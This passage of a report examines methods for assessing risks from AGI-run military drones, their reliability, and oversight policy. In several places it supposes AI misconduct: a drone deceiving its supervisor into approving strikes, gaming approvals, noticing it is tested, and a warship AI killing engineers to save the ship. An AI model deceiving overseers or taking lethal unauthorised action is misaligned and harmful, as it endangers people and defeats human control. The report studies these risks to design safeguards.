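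| Broken nodes | One purpose, value, function, process or object | What the system is for and how it achieves it | The drone gives no weight to the rules of engagement | Who failed to tell whom | No |
| Broken links | One item of information on one link | Who tells whom what | The supervisor never learns that civilians are near the radar | False information; links nobody drew | No |
| Net-HARMS | One task, then another that it affects | The tasks and how they depend on each other | Late target descriptions lead maintainers to skip a check | Harm that doesn't begin with a badly done task | No |
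| STPA | One command at a time | Who controls what, and what feedback they get | A delayed approval overrides an abort | Dangerous situations that analysts don't imagine | No |

The methods overlap more than the table suggests. The old image appears in FMEA as a camera fault, in broken links as a current image that never arrived, and in STPA as a reason for failing to abort. An air force would probably find it with any of the three. The drone that ignores the rules of engagement is easier to miss. Apart from broken nodes, STPA is most likely to reveal it, but only if analysts ask why the drone made a bad decision.

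### Several methods on one system

Published comparisons tend to favour STPA but still find value in other methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes two comparisons for autonomous ships, both of which concluded that STPA covers the most important hazards. It also cites a study of mobile robots that found STPA superior to the bow-tie diagram but recommended using both, and a study of automatic car brakes that found advantages and disadvantages in each of STPA, FMEA and two other methods.

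*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* reports that STPA is often described as finding all the causes that older techniques find, and more. That may be true in principle, since an analyst can identify a broken radio as the reason an abort command had no effect. In practice, the analyst works from commands rather than a parts list and can easily miss a part. Combining methods is common in other fields. Of the 11 studies using fault trees in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, nine also used FMEA.

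The number of findings is a poor basis for comparing the methods. Broken-links analysis produced 137 risks for the Royal Navy's Hawk exercise, while Stanton and colleagues found 88 unsafe control actions in the same exercise with STPA. But the 137 risks include several near-duplicates, and each unsafe control action could have many causes. A fair comparison needs a way to judge the quality of the findings.

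### Reliability, validity and completeness

A method is reliable if it gives the same results when different analysts apply it to the same system, or when one analyst applies it twice. It is valid if the risks it identifies are real. An analysis is complete if it finds all of the real risks. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. For example, if five analysts all forget the village near the radar site, their results can agree perfectly and still be incomplete.

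Researchers usually measure reliability and validity with signal detection theory, which sorts an analyst's answers by comparing them with a reference. The reference can be an expert's analysis, a colleague's, or the analyst's own from a month earlier. A hit (H) is a risk on both lists. A miss (M) is only on the reference list, a false alarm (FA) is only on the analyst's, and a correct rejection (CR) is a possible answer that neither list includes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) uses these formulas:

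- hit rate = H ÷ (H + M)
- false alarm rate = FA ÷ (FA + CR)
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

The MCC runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means no relationship between the lists, 0.2 a weak one, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a strong one.

Suppose experts review 100 possible risks in the radar mission and judge 20 of them real. An analyst lists 10 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The hit rate is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, the false alarm rate is 10 ÷ 80 = 0.125, and the MCC is (700 − 100) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.38.

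The number of correct rejections depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. If the experts had started with 1,000 possible risks and still judged only 20 real, the same analyst's list would score 0.49. In an open-ended assessment, nobody knows how many risks the analyst considered and rightly rejected, so scores from tests with different designs are hard to compare. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* acknowledges that its false alarm rates are low partly for this reason.

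### What the experiments measured

That experiment tested three methods for investigating accidents, two of which are closely related to the methods for prospective assessment. STAMP-CAST uses the same theory and control structures as STPA, and AcciNet uses a task network, as Net-HARMS does. The third, AcciMap, places the causes of an accident on levels from equipment up to government and links the causes to each other.

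Thirty people who worked in human factors or safety analysed the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe with each method, spending an hour on each. They did it all again four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, then compared ten of the more experienced participants with one another. The typical MCC scores were:

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
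| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

None comes near 0.8. STAMP-CAST did best between analysts, perhaps because its control structure and its categories of failure are fairly simple.

Analysts were least consistent at drawing links. When the same person used AcciMap twice, the average hit rate between the two attempts was 0.76 for placing causes on levels but only 0.36 for linking them. Between different people, the hit rate for links was 0.27. This is discouraging for analysts looking for emergent risks, which arise from interactions. In an earlier study described in the paper, three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links.

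The test was also easier than a real assessment. The researchers gave participants the causes of the crash, a finished control structure and a finished task network, so participants only had to sort the causes. Analysts assessing an imagined drone have to build the model and identify the failures themselves, which leaves much more room for disagreement. However, few participants knew the methods well beforehand (only two rated their expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high), and practised analysts might agree more.

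Researchers have also run a signal detection test on STPA, broken links and Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants used the methods on two occasions. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

STPA outperformed the other methods more clearly in a smaller study. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and MCC against a benchmark analysis. But only one analyst used each method, so the result could reflect the analyst as much as the method.

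Ordinary practitioners have struggled with Net-HARMS. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) trained 67 healthcare workers in the method and asked them to find risks in giving patients medication. The workers' results had poor validity for both task risks and emergent risks when compared with an expert analysis.

None of these experiments tested fault trees or FMEA, so the low scores are not evidence that the older methods are more reliable. The experiments also did not test broken nodes, the method that produced the finding that an AGI drone's values could be its most dangerous point of failure.

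### Who checks the experts?

All the validity scores depend on the benchmark. In Dallat and colleagues' test of Net-HARMS, two of the method's designers did the benchmark analysis and subject matter experts reviewed it. When experts then examined the participants' false alarms, they found that these might be credible risks.

If five of the ten false alarms in the radar example turn out to be real risks that the experts missed, the analyst's MCC rises from 0.38 to 0.58. Validity tests of this kind therefore measure agreement with experts, and they lower an analyst's score for finding real risks that the experts missed. This is a serious drawback when the technology is unfamiliar.

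A better test is to compare a method's predictions with what later happens. Stanton, who helped to develop the broken-links method, distinguishes concurrent validity, which concerns present performance, from predictive validity, which concerns future performance. The comparison of Net-HARMS with injury records from outdoor trips comes closer to testing predictive validity, but those accidents were of a familiar type, and AGI-run drones have no accident records to compare predictions with.

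### Is disagreement a fault?

Human factors researchers disagree about how much reliability matters. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon, Read and colleagues (2020) set out their own conflicting views. Salmon argues that low agreement can be a good sign, because a regulator, a manager and a front-line worker see different parts of a system and so list different risks, and their combined list is better than any one of theirs. Read thinks it may be wrong to hold a method for understanding a complex system to the same standard as one that measures something, such as fatigue.

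Stanton is more critical, asking why anyone should take the profession seriously if it doesn't know whether its methods work. Stanton accepts that high reliability may be undesirable when analysts use a method creatively, because it could narrow the range of ideas, but wants much higher reliability for large safety-critical projects, where several analysts have to combine their results.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* objects that combining unreliable analyses increases false alarms as well as hits. In the radar example, suppose five analysts work independently, each with a 50% chance of listing each of the 20 real risks and a 12.5% chance of listing each of the 80 others. Their combined list would contain about 19 of the real risks and about 39 false alarms.

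The analysts could keep only the risks that at least two of them had listed. That would filter out careless errors, leaving about 16 real risks and 10 false alarms. But it would also drop any risk that only one person was in a position to see, such as a shortcut known only to the maintainer. Salmon's argument is strong when analysts disagree because they know different things, but it doesn't explain why one analyst, working alone on the same crash, should draw mostly different links four weeks later.

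### How much is missing?

Completeness is the hardest of the three properties to establish because nobody has a list of all the real risks, but methods can make gaps easier to see. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal structure for the causal scenarios in STPA, partly so that reviewers can check them for completeness and partly to help beginners who get stuck. A reviewer can use this structure to confirm that an analyst has considered every kind of cause for each unsafe command in the model. This check does not cover controllers that the model leaves out.

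Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many risks both have missed, with a calculation ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 risks, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the risks, there are 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so both missed about 42.

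The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training will tend to find the same risks and miss the same ones, which makes the estimated total too low. Even so, an air force would learn more from the estimate than from the length of either list. The method requires a second team, which studies of imagined AGI systems have generally lacked.

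### No accidents and few experts

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* lists the lack of validation outside the research team as a limitation. The researchers counter that they have long experience of road safety and that some of them developed the methods. They add that no experts were available because, as far as they knew, nobody was developing an AGI system to manage roads.

Nobody was an expert on MILTON, but traffic controllers, police officers and AI safety researchers each knew parts of the setting it would work in, and could have looked for mistakes in the networks or risks missing from the list. Working air traffic controllers did something similar for free flight in Dekker and Woods's study. Analysts who know how to apply a method can also still make a wrong assumption about what an AGI would do.

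Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022) faced a milder version of the problem when they studied an autonomous passenger ferry in Norway for *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*. They wanted to involve the operators who would supervise the ferry from shore, but no certified operators existed, so they recruited people with relevant backgrounds. The workshop had twelve participants, including four members of the design and engineering team. The group went step by step through a single scenario in which the ferry signals for help.

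The workshop found problems that the project's earlier hazard analysis had missed. Nobody had decided when the operator must intervene, how alarms should work, or what would happen to the passengers once the ferry had anchored in a safe place. These findings are useful, and anyone can check them by reading the plans. The evidence that the method is valid is weaker, because it rests partly on participants saying they believed the results.

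This suggests dividing the findings about an imagined drone into two kinds. Some are gaps in a plan, such as a missing rule for what the drone does after losing its link, which outsiders can verify today. Others are about how the drone would behave, such as choosing misleading images, and neither the analysts' experience nor a reviewer's agreement can verify them.

### The dispute over numbers

The broken links study of MILTON identified 363 risks but did not estimate their likelihoods. A designer who can't address them all at once has to choose an order, which implies a judgement about which risks matter most.

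*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues for making that judgement explicit. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each chain of events is and how much harm it would do. Nuclear engineers use it to find the chains that could damage a reactor core and to work out where to add protection. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues propose tracing paths from a feature of the system, such as a capability, to harm in society. Assessors then put the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands, for example one for each power of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

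They acknowledge that an AI system, unlike a reactor, can fail in new ways, so its failure rate can't be calculated from the rates of its parts. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and they use broad bands because of this uncertainty.

Hoem and colleagues doubt that such figures help when the knowledge behind them is weak. Any estimate for autonomous ships would be highly uncertain because the ships have too little operating data and too much complex software. They also think average expected losses can mislead designers. In their workshop, they told participants not to spend long arguing about probabilities and to look for more safeguards instead.

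An example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose analysts of the radar mission want to rank two risks that could each kill civilians, and all the figures are invented:

| Risk | Estimated likelihood per mission | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming stops an order to abort | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Tests of similar radios |
| The drone misleads its supervisor into approving a bad strike | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 | Opinion |

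With the same information, the analysts can rank either jamming or deception as more likely, depending on how they reduce each range to a single number. If they take the middle of each range on a scale of powers of ten, jamming is about ten times as likely as deception (roughly 3 in 1,000 against 3 in 10,000). If they take the ordinary average of the two ends, deception is about nine times as likely as jamming (roughly 5 in 100 against 5.5 in 1,000).

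Giving ranges is still better than giving none, because the width of the second range shows where knowledge is lacking. It would be a mistake to reduce that range to a single figure and then forget where the figure came from. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, guard against this by judging the strength of the background knowledge as well as likelihood and severity. They would consider how much relevant data exists, whether the assumptions hold, how well people understand the processes involved, and whether experts agree. Their scheme would treat the two risks in the table differently even if both were assigned the same likelihood.

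Analysts can also rank findings by expert scores. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the electric air taxi project shortlisted unsafe control actions. A regulator, an air traffic service, an aircraft company and a landing-site company agreed on a severity scale from 1 to 20. Deaths of everyone involved scored 20, loss of the whole aircraft 17 and complete loss of customer satisfaction 16, well above minor injuries at 10. Experts also scored how critical each unsafe action was and how easily people could detect and control it.

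The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to see how much the ranking depended on the experts' scores. They describe the result as more objective. It is more robust to disagreement among those experts, but varying the scores can't reveal an error that all the experts share. The severity scale also reflects choices that passengers might not have made.

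Much of the dispute disappears once the purpose of an assessment is clear. Hoem and colleagues distinguish between formative assessments, which help people improve a design, and summative ones, which establish whether it meets a safety target. An unranked list of possible failures can be very useful for improving a drone's display, but deciding whether the drone is safe enough to carry a live missile requires some idea of how often it will fail, which the list can't provide.

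### Simulation as a partial check

Most human factors methods for studying whole systems can describe a system but can't simulate or predict its behaviour, which Salmon and colleagues count among the discipline's main problems. For example, a broken links analysis can show that a supervisor might approve a strike without a current image, but not how often supervisors would do so or whether they would notice the problem ten seconds later.

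A simulator can test such a prediction. Experimenters could withhold the image from pilots during a busy mission and count how many still approve the strike. If every pilot refuses, the risk the analysts described looks much less important, though delayed strikes might become a new concern. Hoem and colleagues, whose participants saw only screenshots, suggest presenting scenarios in a simulation that people can pause for discussion or replay with different actions.

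Simulation also shows the effects of timing, which are easy to overlook on paper. Running a model thousands of times, with requests arriving at random times, would show how often requests from several drones come close together.

The drone is the difficult part to simulate. If programmers write a drone that deceives its supervisor, the simulation can show whether supervisors notice the deception, but not whether a real AGI would attempt it. Having a present-day AI agent control the simulated drone would be more informative, because nobody would have scripted its choices. The results would still apply only to that agent in that simulator, and a more capable successor might behave differently or recognise that it was being tested.

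### What flight tests could settle

Pilots in the US drone programme now direct semi-autonomous combat aircraft in flight, which analysts had no chance to study when Salmon's team began its work. Tests with simulated weapons could check several predictions cheaply. Testers could cut the link to one of two drones just as the pilot calls off an attack, then see whether the pilot realises that only the other drone has turned back. They could ask pilots at random moments what each drone is doing and compare the answers with the drones' logs. They could also change a drone's software between flights and record whether pilots keep expecting the old behaviour.

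A failure in such a test would be strong evidence that the risk is real, but success would be weaker evidence of safety. A hundred aborted attacks without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3% in conditions like those of the test. Some predictions also can't be tested yet. Today's semi-autonomous drones don't devise their own plans to win approval, so their good behaviour would reveal little about an AGI's values. Loss of skill among supervisors could take years to appear.

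Flight tests could also be used to compare the assessment methods fairly, which has not yet been done. Before an exercise, separate teams could each apply one method to the aircraft and give a dated list of predicted problems to someone outside the programme. Afterwards, evaluators could count how many of the problems that occurred each team had predicted and how many it had missed, without needing an expert benchmark. They would have to be careful about counting the other predictions as false alarms, since a problem that doesn't occur in two weeks of flying may still occur in a war.

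## From identified risks to design and oversight

A list of possible failures makes a drone safer only if someone acts on it. The radar mission does not specify what the drone does when it loses contact with its supervisor. This gap is a good example of how a finding can lead to a decision.

### One finding, from requirement to signature

Suppose analysts find that jamming can block both links after the supervisor has approved a strike, so that an order to abort never arrives and the drone attacks anyway. A good requirement would be that the drone must not release a missile unless it has received a signal from its supervisor within the previous five seconds (an invented figure). This is better than requiring that "the link must be reliable", because a tester could show that a drone had failed it.

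| Stage | What the project does |
|---|---|
| Design change | Adds a hardware timer, separate from the mission software, that locks the weapon five seconds after the signal stops; makes the abort button stop the signal |
| Interface | Shows the supervisor how long ago the drone last replied and whether its weapon could still be unlocked |
| Training | Has supervisors practise losing the link in mid-attack and warning the aircraft behind that the radar may still be working |
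| Test | Cuts the link at random moments in simulated attacks, and asks pilots what they think the drone is doing |
| Acceptance | Asks a named official to accept the risk that remains |

Because the abort button also stops the signal, the weapon locks even if the abort message is lost. If only the link from the drone fails, the supervisor receives nothing, but the drone may still be receiving signals and its weapon may still be live. A display that showed "weapon locked" whenever the drone went silent would then be dangerously wrong. The display should show "unknown" until five seconds after the supervisor's own station has stopped sending.

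If engineers cut the link in 300 simulated attacks and the drone never fires late, they can be 95% confident that it would fire late in fewer than about 1% of such attacks. The earlier fault tree assumed that the timer fails only once in 10,000 attempts. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a timer on a bench but not for a drone in the air.

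Some risk remains because the timer can't recall a missile after launch and lets an enemy protect the radar by jamming the link. The design therefore moves some risk from civilians to friendly aircrews, much as flying the Hawk higher moved risk from its pilots to ships' crews. Whoever accepts this transfer of risk should have authority over the whole mission, because a manager responsible only for the drone might see only the benefit.

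The record of that decision should link the five-second limit to the original finding. Otherwise, engineers who later want fewer interrupted attacks might extend the limit to 30 seconds without knowing what it was for.

### Why removing a hazard comes before warning about it

MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards in an order of preference. For the lost link, the options might be:

| Order | Kind of safeguard | Radar mission |
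|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard by choosing a different design | The drone only finds radars, and carries no missile |
| 2 | Change the design to reduce the risk | The drone attacks only from positions where both links are strong |
| 3 | Add a safety device | The timer locks the weapon |
| 4 | Add a warning | An alert tells the supervisor that the link is weakening |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Supervisors learn to cancel doubtful strikes early |

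A warning works only if a sensor detects the problem and the supervisor notices the alert, understands it and acts in time. If each of these four steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the warning prevents harm only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Leaving the drone unarmed prevents it from striking civilians regardless of how the supervisor responds.

Removing the drone's missile would not make the mission safe, however, because a crewed aircraft would then have to make the attack. Its pilot would be at risk and might also mistake a weather radar for a military one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) accounts for this by specifying in its definitions that minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

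AI also complicates the ranking. Retraining a drone to give more weight to the rules of engagement would rank near the top if it counts as a design change, but engineers can't inspect the result as they could a redesigned latch. A crude lock outside the software may therefore deserve more confidence, even though it ranks lower.

Human factors findings often end up at the bottom of the order, as advice to train people better. Training is sometimes the right answer, but often it is the only option left because the analysts arrived after the design was final, as they did with the Hawk, which lacked a radar altimeter.

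### Safeguards on developers, in the AI and around it

Salmon and colleagues propose new safeguards for the risks that existing processes can't manage. These would apply to the developers of an AGI, within the AGI itself, and in the wider sociotechnical system. A UniSC page gives examples from the team's research project. Safeguards within the AGI include common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules, while those in the wider system include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure. For developers, the page gives only the aim of making sure they create safe systems.

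The grouping is a useful reminder not to put every safeguard in one place. A drone that found a way round its own decision rules would still face an outside monitor. But most of these examples are topics, and an engineer would have to turn them into something much more definite:

| Proposed safeguard | A specific version for the radar mission | Could testers check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers create safe systems | An independent team tests each new recognition network on images that the manufacturer has never seen | Yes |
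| Decision rules in the AGI | The drone asks for approval again if anyone enters the site after the first approval | Yes, in simulation and on a range |
| Morals in the AGI | The drone never trades civilian lives for a faster mission | Only by sampling its behaviour |
| Monitoring in the wider system | Another aircraft photographs a random sample of the sites that the drone reports as destroyed | Yes |

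Morals are the least testable safeguard, but they most directly address the problem of a drone with the wrong goals. McLean has suggested a more concrete safeguard, which is to set minimum and maximum priorities for each of an AGI's goals. Engineers could give compliance with the rules of engagement a minimum priority that no number of destroyed radars could outweigh. This would work in a system whose priorities are numbers that engineers can read and set, but it would be much harder to enforce in a system that had learned its priorities in training. Even with a fixed minimum, the drone could still interpret "compliance" in a way that suits its other goals.

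The wider literature has a similar imbalance. Maathuis and Cools, in *Risks and Control Measures*, reviewed research on safeguards for autonomous weapons, starting from 10,354 search results. Some of the technical measures they describe are specific enough to build. One plans routes around areas of GPS jamming, which makes the journey longer, and another switches a drone to a secure mode when it detects an attack on its computer. For human oversight, however, the review proposes "multi-layered human oversight protocols", which is too vague to build from. Maathuis and Cools state that they kept only studies from 2023, yet they discuss many older ones, so their review is more useful for learning what kinds of safeguards have been proposed than for judging how common each kind is.

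### Can existing processes handle the ordinary failures?

Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of the risks of sub-optimal performance. This is convincing for radios, latches and displays. The lost-link example needed only a timer and some trials.

The claim is less convincing for learned software. A drone that mistakes a weather radar for a military one is an ordinary case of poor performance, yet conventional hazard analysis does not handle such errors well. The claim holds best if "existing processes" includes the newer methods for AI that the Army and others are still developing.

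A safety process may also fail to manage risks that it could manage. The US military had safety processes in place long before 2003, but they didn't prevent the Patriot shootdowns that year.

### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The version in force took effect in January 2023 and was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

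The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, identify and prioritise them first. Most new autonomous weapons must be approved by three senior officials before formal development and by three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems supervised by an operator don't need these approvals, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

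The drone in the radar mission requests approval before every strike, so it would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from both reviews. An AGI-run drone might also be exempt, even if it chose the target, the image and when to request approval, because the supervisor would still make the formal selection. The classification depends on who makes the decision, regardless of how well informed the decision is.

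The rule for lost links could also change the classification. A drone that finishes an approved attack after losing contact is still striking a target its supervisor selected. If it searches for another radar instead, it is selecting targets itself and would need senior approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the pending update should tighten the definitions because people routinely confuse the terms. A clearer boundary would help, but wouldn't by itself bring persuasive semi-autonomous drones under review.

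Some of the requirements that cover both kinds of weapon are human factors work. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, including which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training. Testing must be realistic and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The definition of failure covers "faulty human-machine interaction" and any inability to perform as intended, so it is broad enough to include a drone that games its supervisor's approvals without breaking down.

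The directive also requires a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from its operator if the attack goes outside the limits of time, area and circumstances that the commander intended. This is close to the five-second requirement but would not replace it, because a drone that never received an order to abort could still be within all its limits.

The directive names no human factors method and sets no limit on a supervisor's workload or on the number of weapons one person may direct. The timing of the senior reviews is a bigger weakness. Before formal development, reviewers check that the design will allow human judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The explicit check that operators can understand the interface comes only at the review before fielding, when changing it costs far more. A programme could therefore pass the early review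 even if no supervisor has tried the supervision it describes.

Because of that phrase about envisioned processes, analysts could offer a broken links analysis, or a trial like the one Dekker and Woods ran with air traffic controllers, as evidence of whether the planned supervision would work.

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the phrase into law. That would make the requirement harder to drop without making it easier to test. For the radar mission, a testable version might be that experienced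 pilots, working at a realistic pace, must refuse at least 95% of the wrong targets that testers mix in with the right ones.

### British duty holders and software that decides

The UK's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied positions on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. On its own, that phrase is no more testable than the American one, but British practice is clearer about who is accountable for a risk.

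The armed forces set up their system of duty holders after a 2009 report by Charles Haddon-Cave on the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain how it works in the Royal Navy. Equipment authorities establish that a machine is "safe to operate", and training authorities make sure people can "operate safely". Similarly, a civilian car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. A ship's commanding officer brings the equipment and people together and can accept minor risks, but more serious risks to life go to more senior duty holders.

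This provides the signature for the lost-link example. It also calls for human factors work through training and procedures, but separates that work from assessing the machine. The confusion over the word "confirmed" in the radar mission could go undetected because the software meets its specification and the supervisor has passed the training course.

Software that makes its own decisions is even harder to fit into this division. Spayne and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a warship's machinery and detects a fire near leaking fuel. It calculates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape in time, so it seals them in and removes the oxygen, killing them to save the ship. An inspector would find that the valves worked, and no training record would cover the decision. The researchers propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", in which data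 scientists would examine how the AI was trained.

The proposal rests on a literature review and 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, and the researchers were still testing their assurance model with potential users. Checking the training data would help with the misidentified weather radar, but it could do little about misunderstandings between drone and supervisor unless someone were also responsible for the two together. The researchers' early analysis suggests that some autonomous systems will never qualify, which they take as a reason to ask first whether a task needs autonomy.

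### A European drone that loses its link

The human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding case study that comes closest to the methods in the human factors studies. In it, an operator flies a small armed drone towards enemy armoured vehicles, using its autonomous attack mode for only the third time in the field. The AI can't tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles, so she keeps the mode off while flying over her own troops. A colleague's drone loses its signal during a manual attack. The operator then confirms her target and switches the mode on, and her video feed cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. A teammate watching through another drone tells her the attack worked.

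The annex traces the effects of signal loss from the task up to the regulator. Without the signal, nobody can abort the attack. The operator doesn't know why the link failed or whether the drone is still heading for the target, which adds to her workload and stress. The annex suggests that training should cover what the drone does if it loses sight of the vehicle, including whether it looks for another. It also calls for support for operators after friendly-fire accidents they could not stop.

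The case also raises a problem for the five-second timer. This drone has an autonomous mode so that it can finish an attack through jamming, and a lock that engaged whenever the signal stopped would prevent that. The annex proposes settling the rules before launch, an approach it calls "human-before-the-loop". That could be acceptable against armoured vehicles far from friendly troops and civilians, but it would be a poor choice for attacking a radar beside an occupied building, so one rule for lost links is unlikely to suit both missions.

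The annex calls for much more human factors work than the US directive does, but it is less binding. It sets no threshold that an interface must meet and names no official who must reject a drone that falls short. It acknowledges that regulation does not yet make clear who has authority as a weapon moves between levels of autonomy.

### What a legal review needs to know

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

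Article 36 doesn't mention human factors, but a reviewer may need findings from the field. If the reviewer concludes that a drone is lawful because a supervisor approves each strike, that conclusion depends on the supervisor being able to recognise an unlawful strike. Evidence that hurried supervisors miss most wrong targets would be directly relevant to the review, but a reviewer who sees only the drone's specification would have no reason to ask for it.

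A treaty is unlikely to settle these questions soon. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

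### Hancock's objection

Hancock, a human factors researcher at the University of Central Florida, doubts that the discipline will have much effect on AGI. Hancock argues that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps their profits and drop it when it seems to threaten them. Even the advice they accept reaches products through design standards that take years to write, and Hancock expects AGI to develop too fast for that.

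Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, wrote that human factors had a "crucial role to play" in AGI, so Hancock is not hostile to the discipline. The two positions are compatible, since people can ignore advice they badly need. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* also reported little evidence that human factors was contributing to AGI development programmes.

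A delivery date can affect an air force much as the pursuit of profit affects a company. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Such a command may be unwilling to wait months for a study. McLean concedes that most human factors methods are slow and produce a static picture, which is poorly suited to a drone whose software changes every few weeks.

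The usual reply is to start the analysis early. Salmon wants human factors specialists involved throughout an AGI's development, starting now, and Burns urges them to join AI teams without waiting to be invited and to publish where computer scientists will read their work. Starting early deals fairly well with the slowness of the methods, because analysis delays a project much less while the design is still a document, and the hazard analysis of the XQ-58A drone took less than two weeks. Stanton's argument that AGI is probably some way off, which leaves time to prepare, is less convincing now than when it was made.

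Raising risks early doesn't guarantee influence, though. Hawley's warning came 11 years before the Patriot shootdowns and didn't prevent them. Specialists also need someone who is obliged to answer them. The Pentagon could require each programme to bring its human factors findings, with a written response to each, to the first senior review. It could also extend that review to semi-autonomous drones that propose their own targets. This could become a paper exercise, in which analysts submit hundreds of near-identical risks and managers answer each with "train the operator". Restricting the requirement to findings that could affect a decision to use force would keep the list short enough for officials to read.

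Interviews by Spayne and colleagues suggest that skipping human factors analysis can also be slow and expensive. Several interviewees described developers of autonomous vehicles and ships who left out manual controls because they assumed nobody would ever need them. Some had to add the controls later, and others abandoned their trials. These accounts are anonymous recollections and include no cost figures.

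The best answer to Hancock would be a drone whose design changed because of a prospective human factors study, but no such case appears to have been published. The XQ-58A analysis comes closest, but it used a method from systems safety and came too late to change the design. Australia's comparison of early warning aircraft covered designs with a crew on board. The lack of examples could be due to military secrecy, or to engineers fixing problems without writing about them. Air forces could help settle the question by publishing, even years later, how many findings from each study led to a changed requirement.
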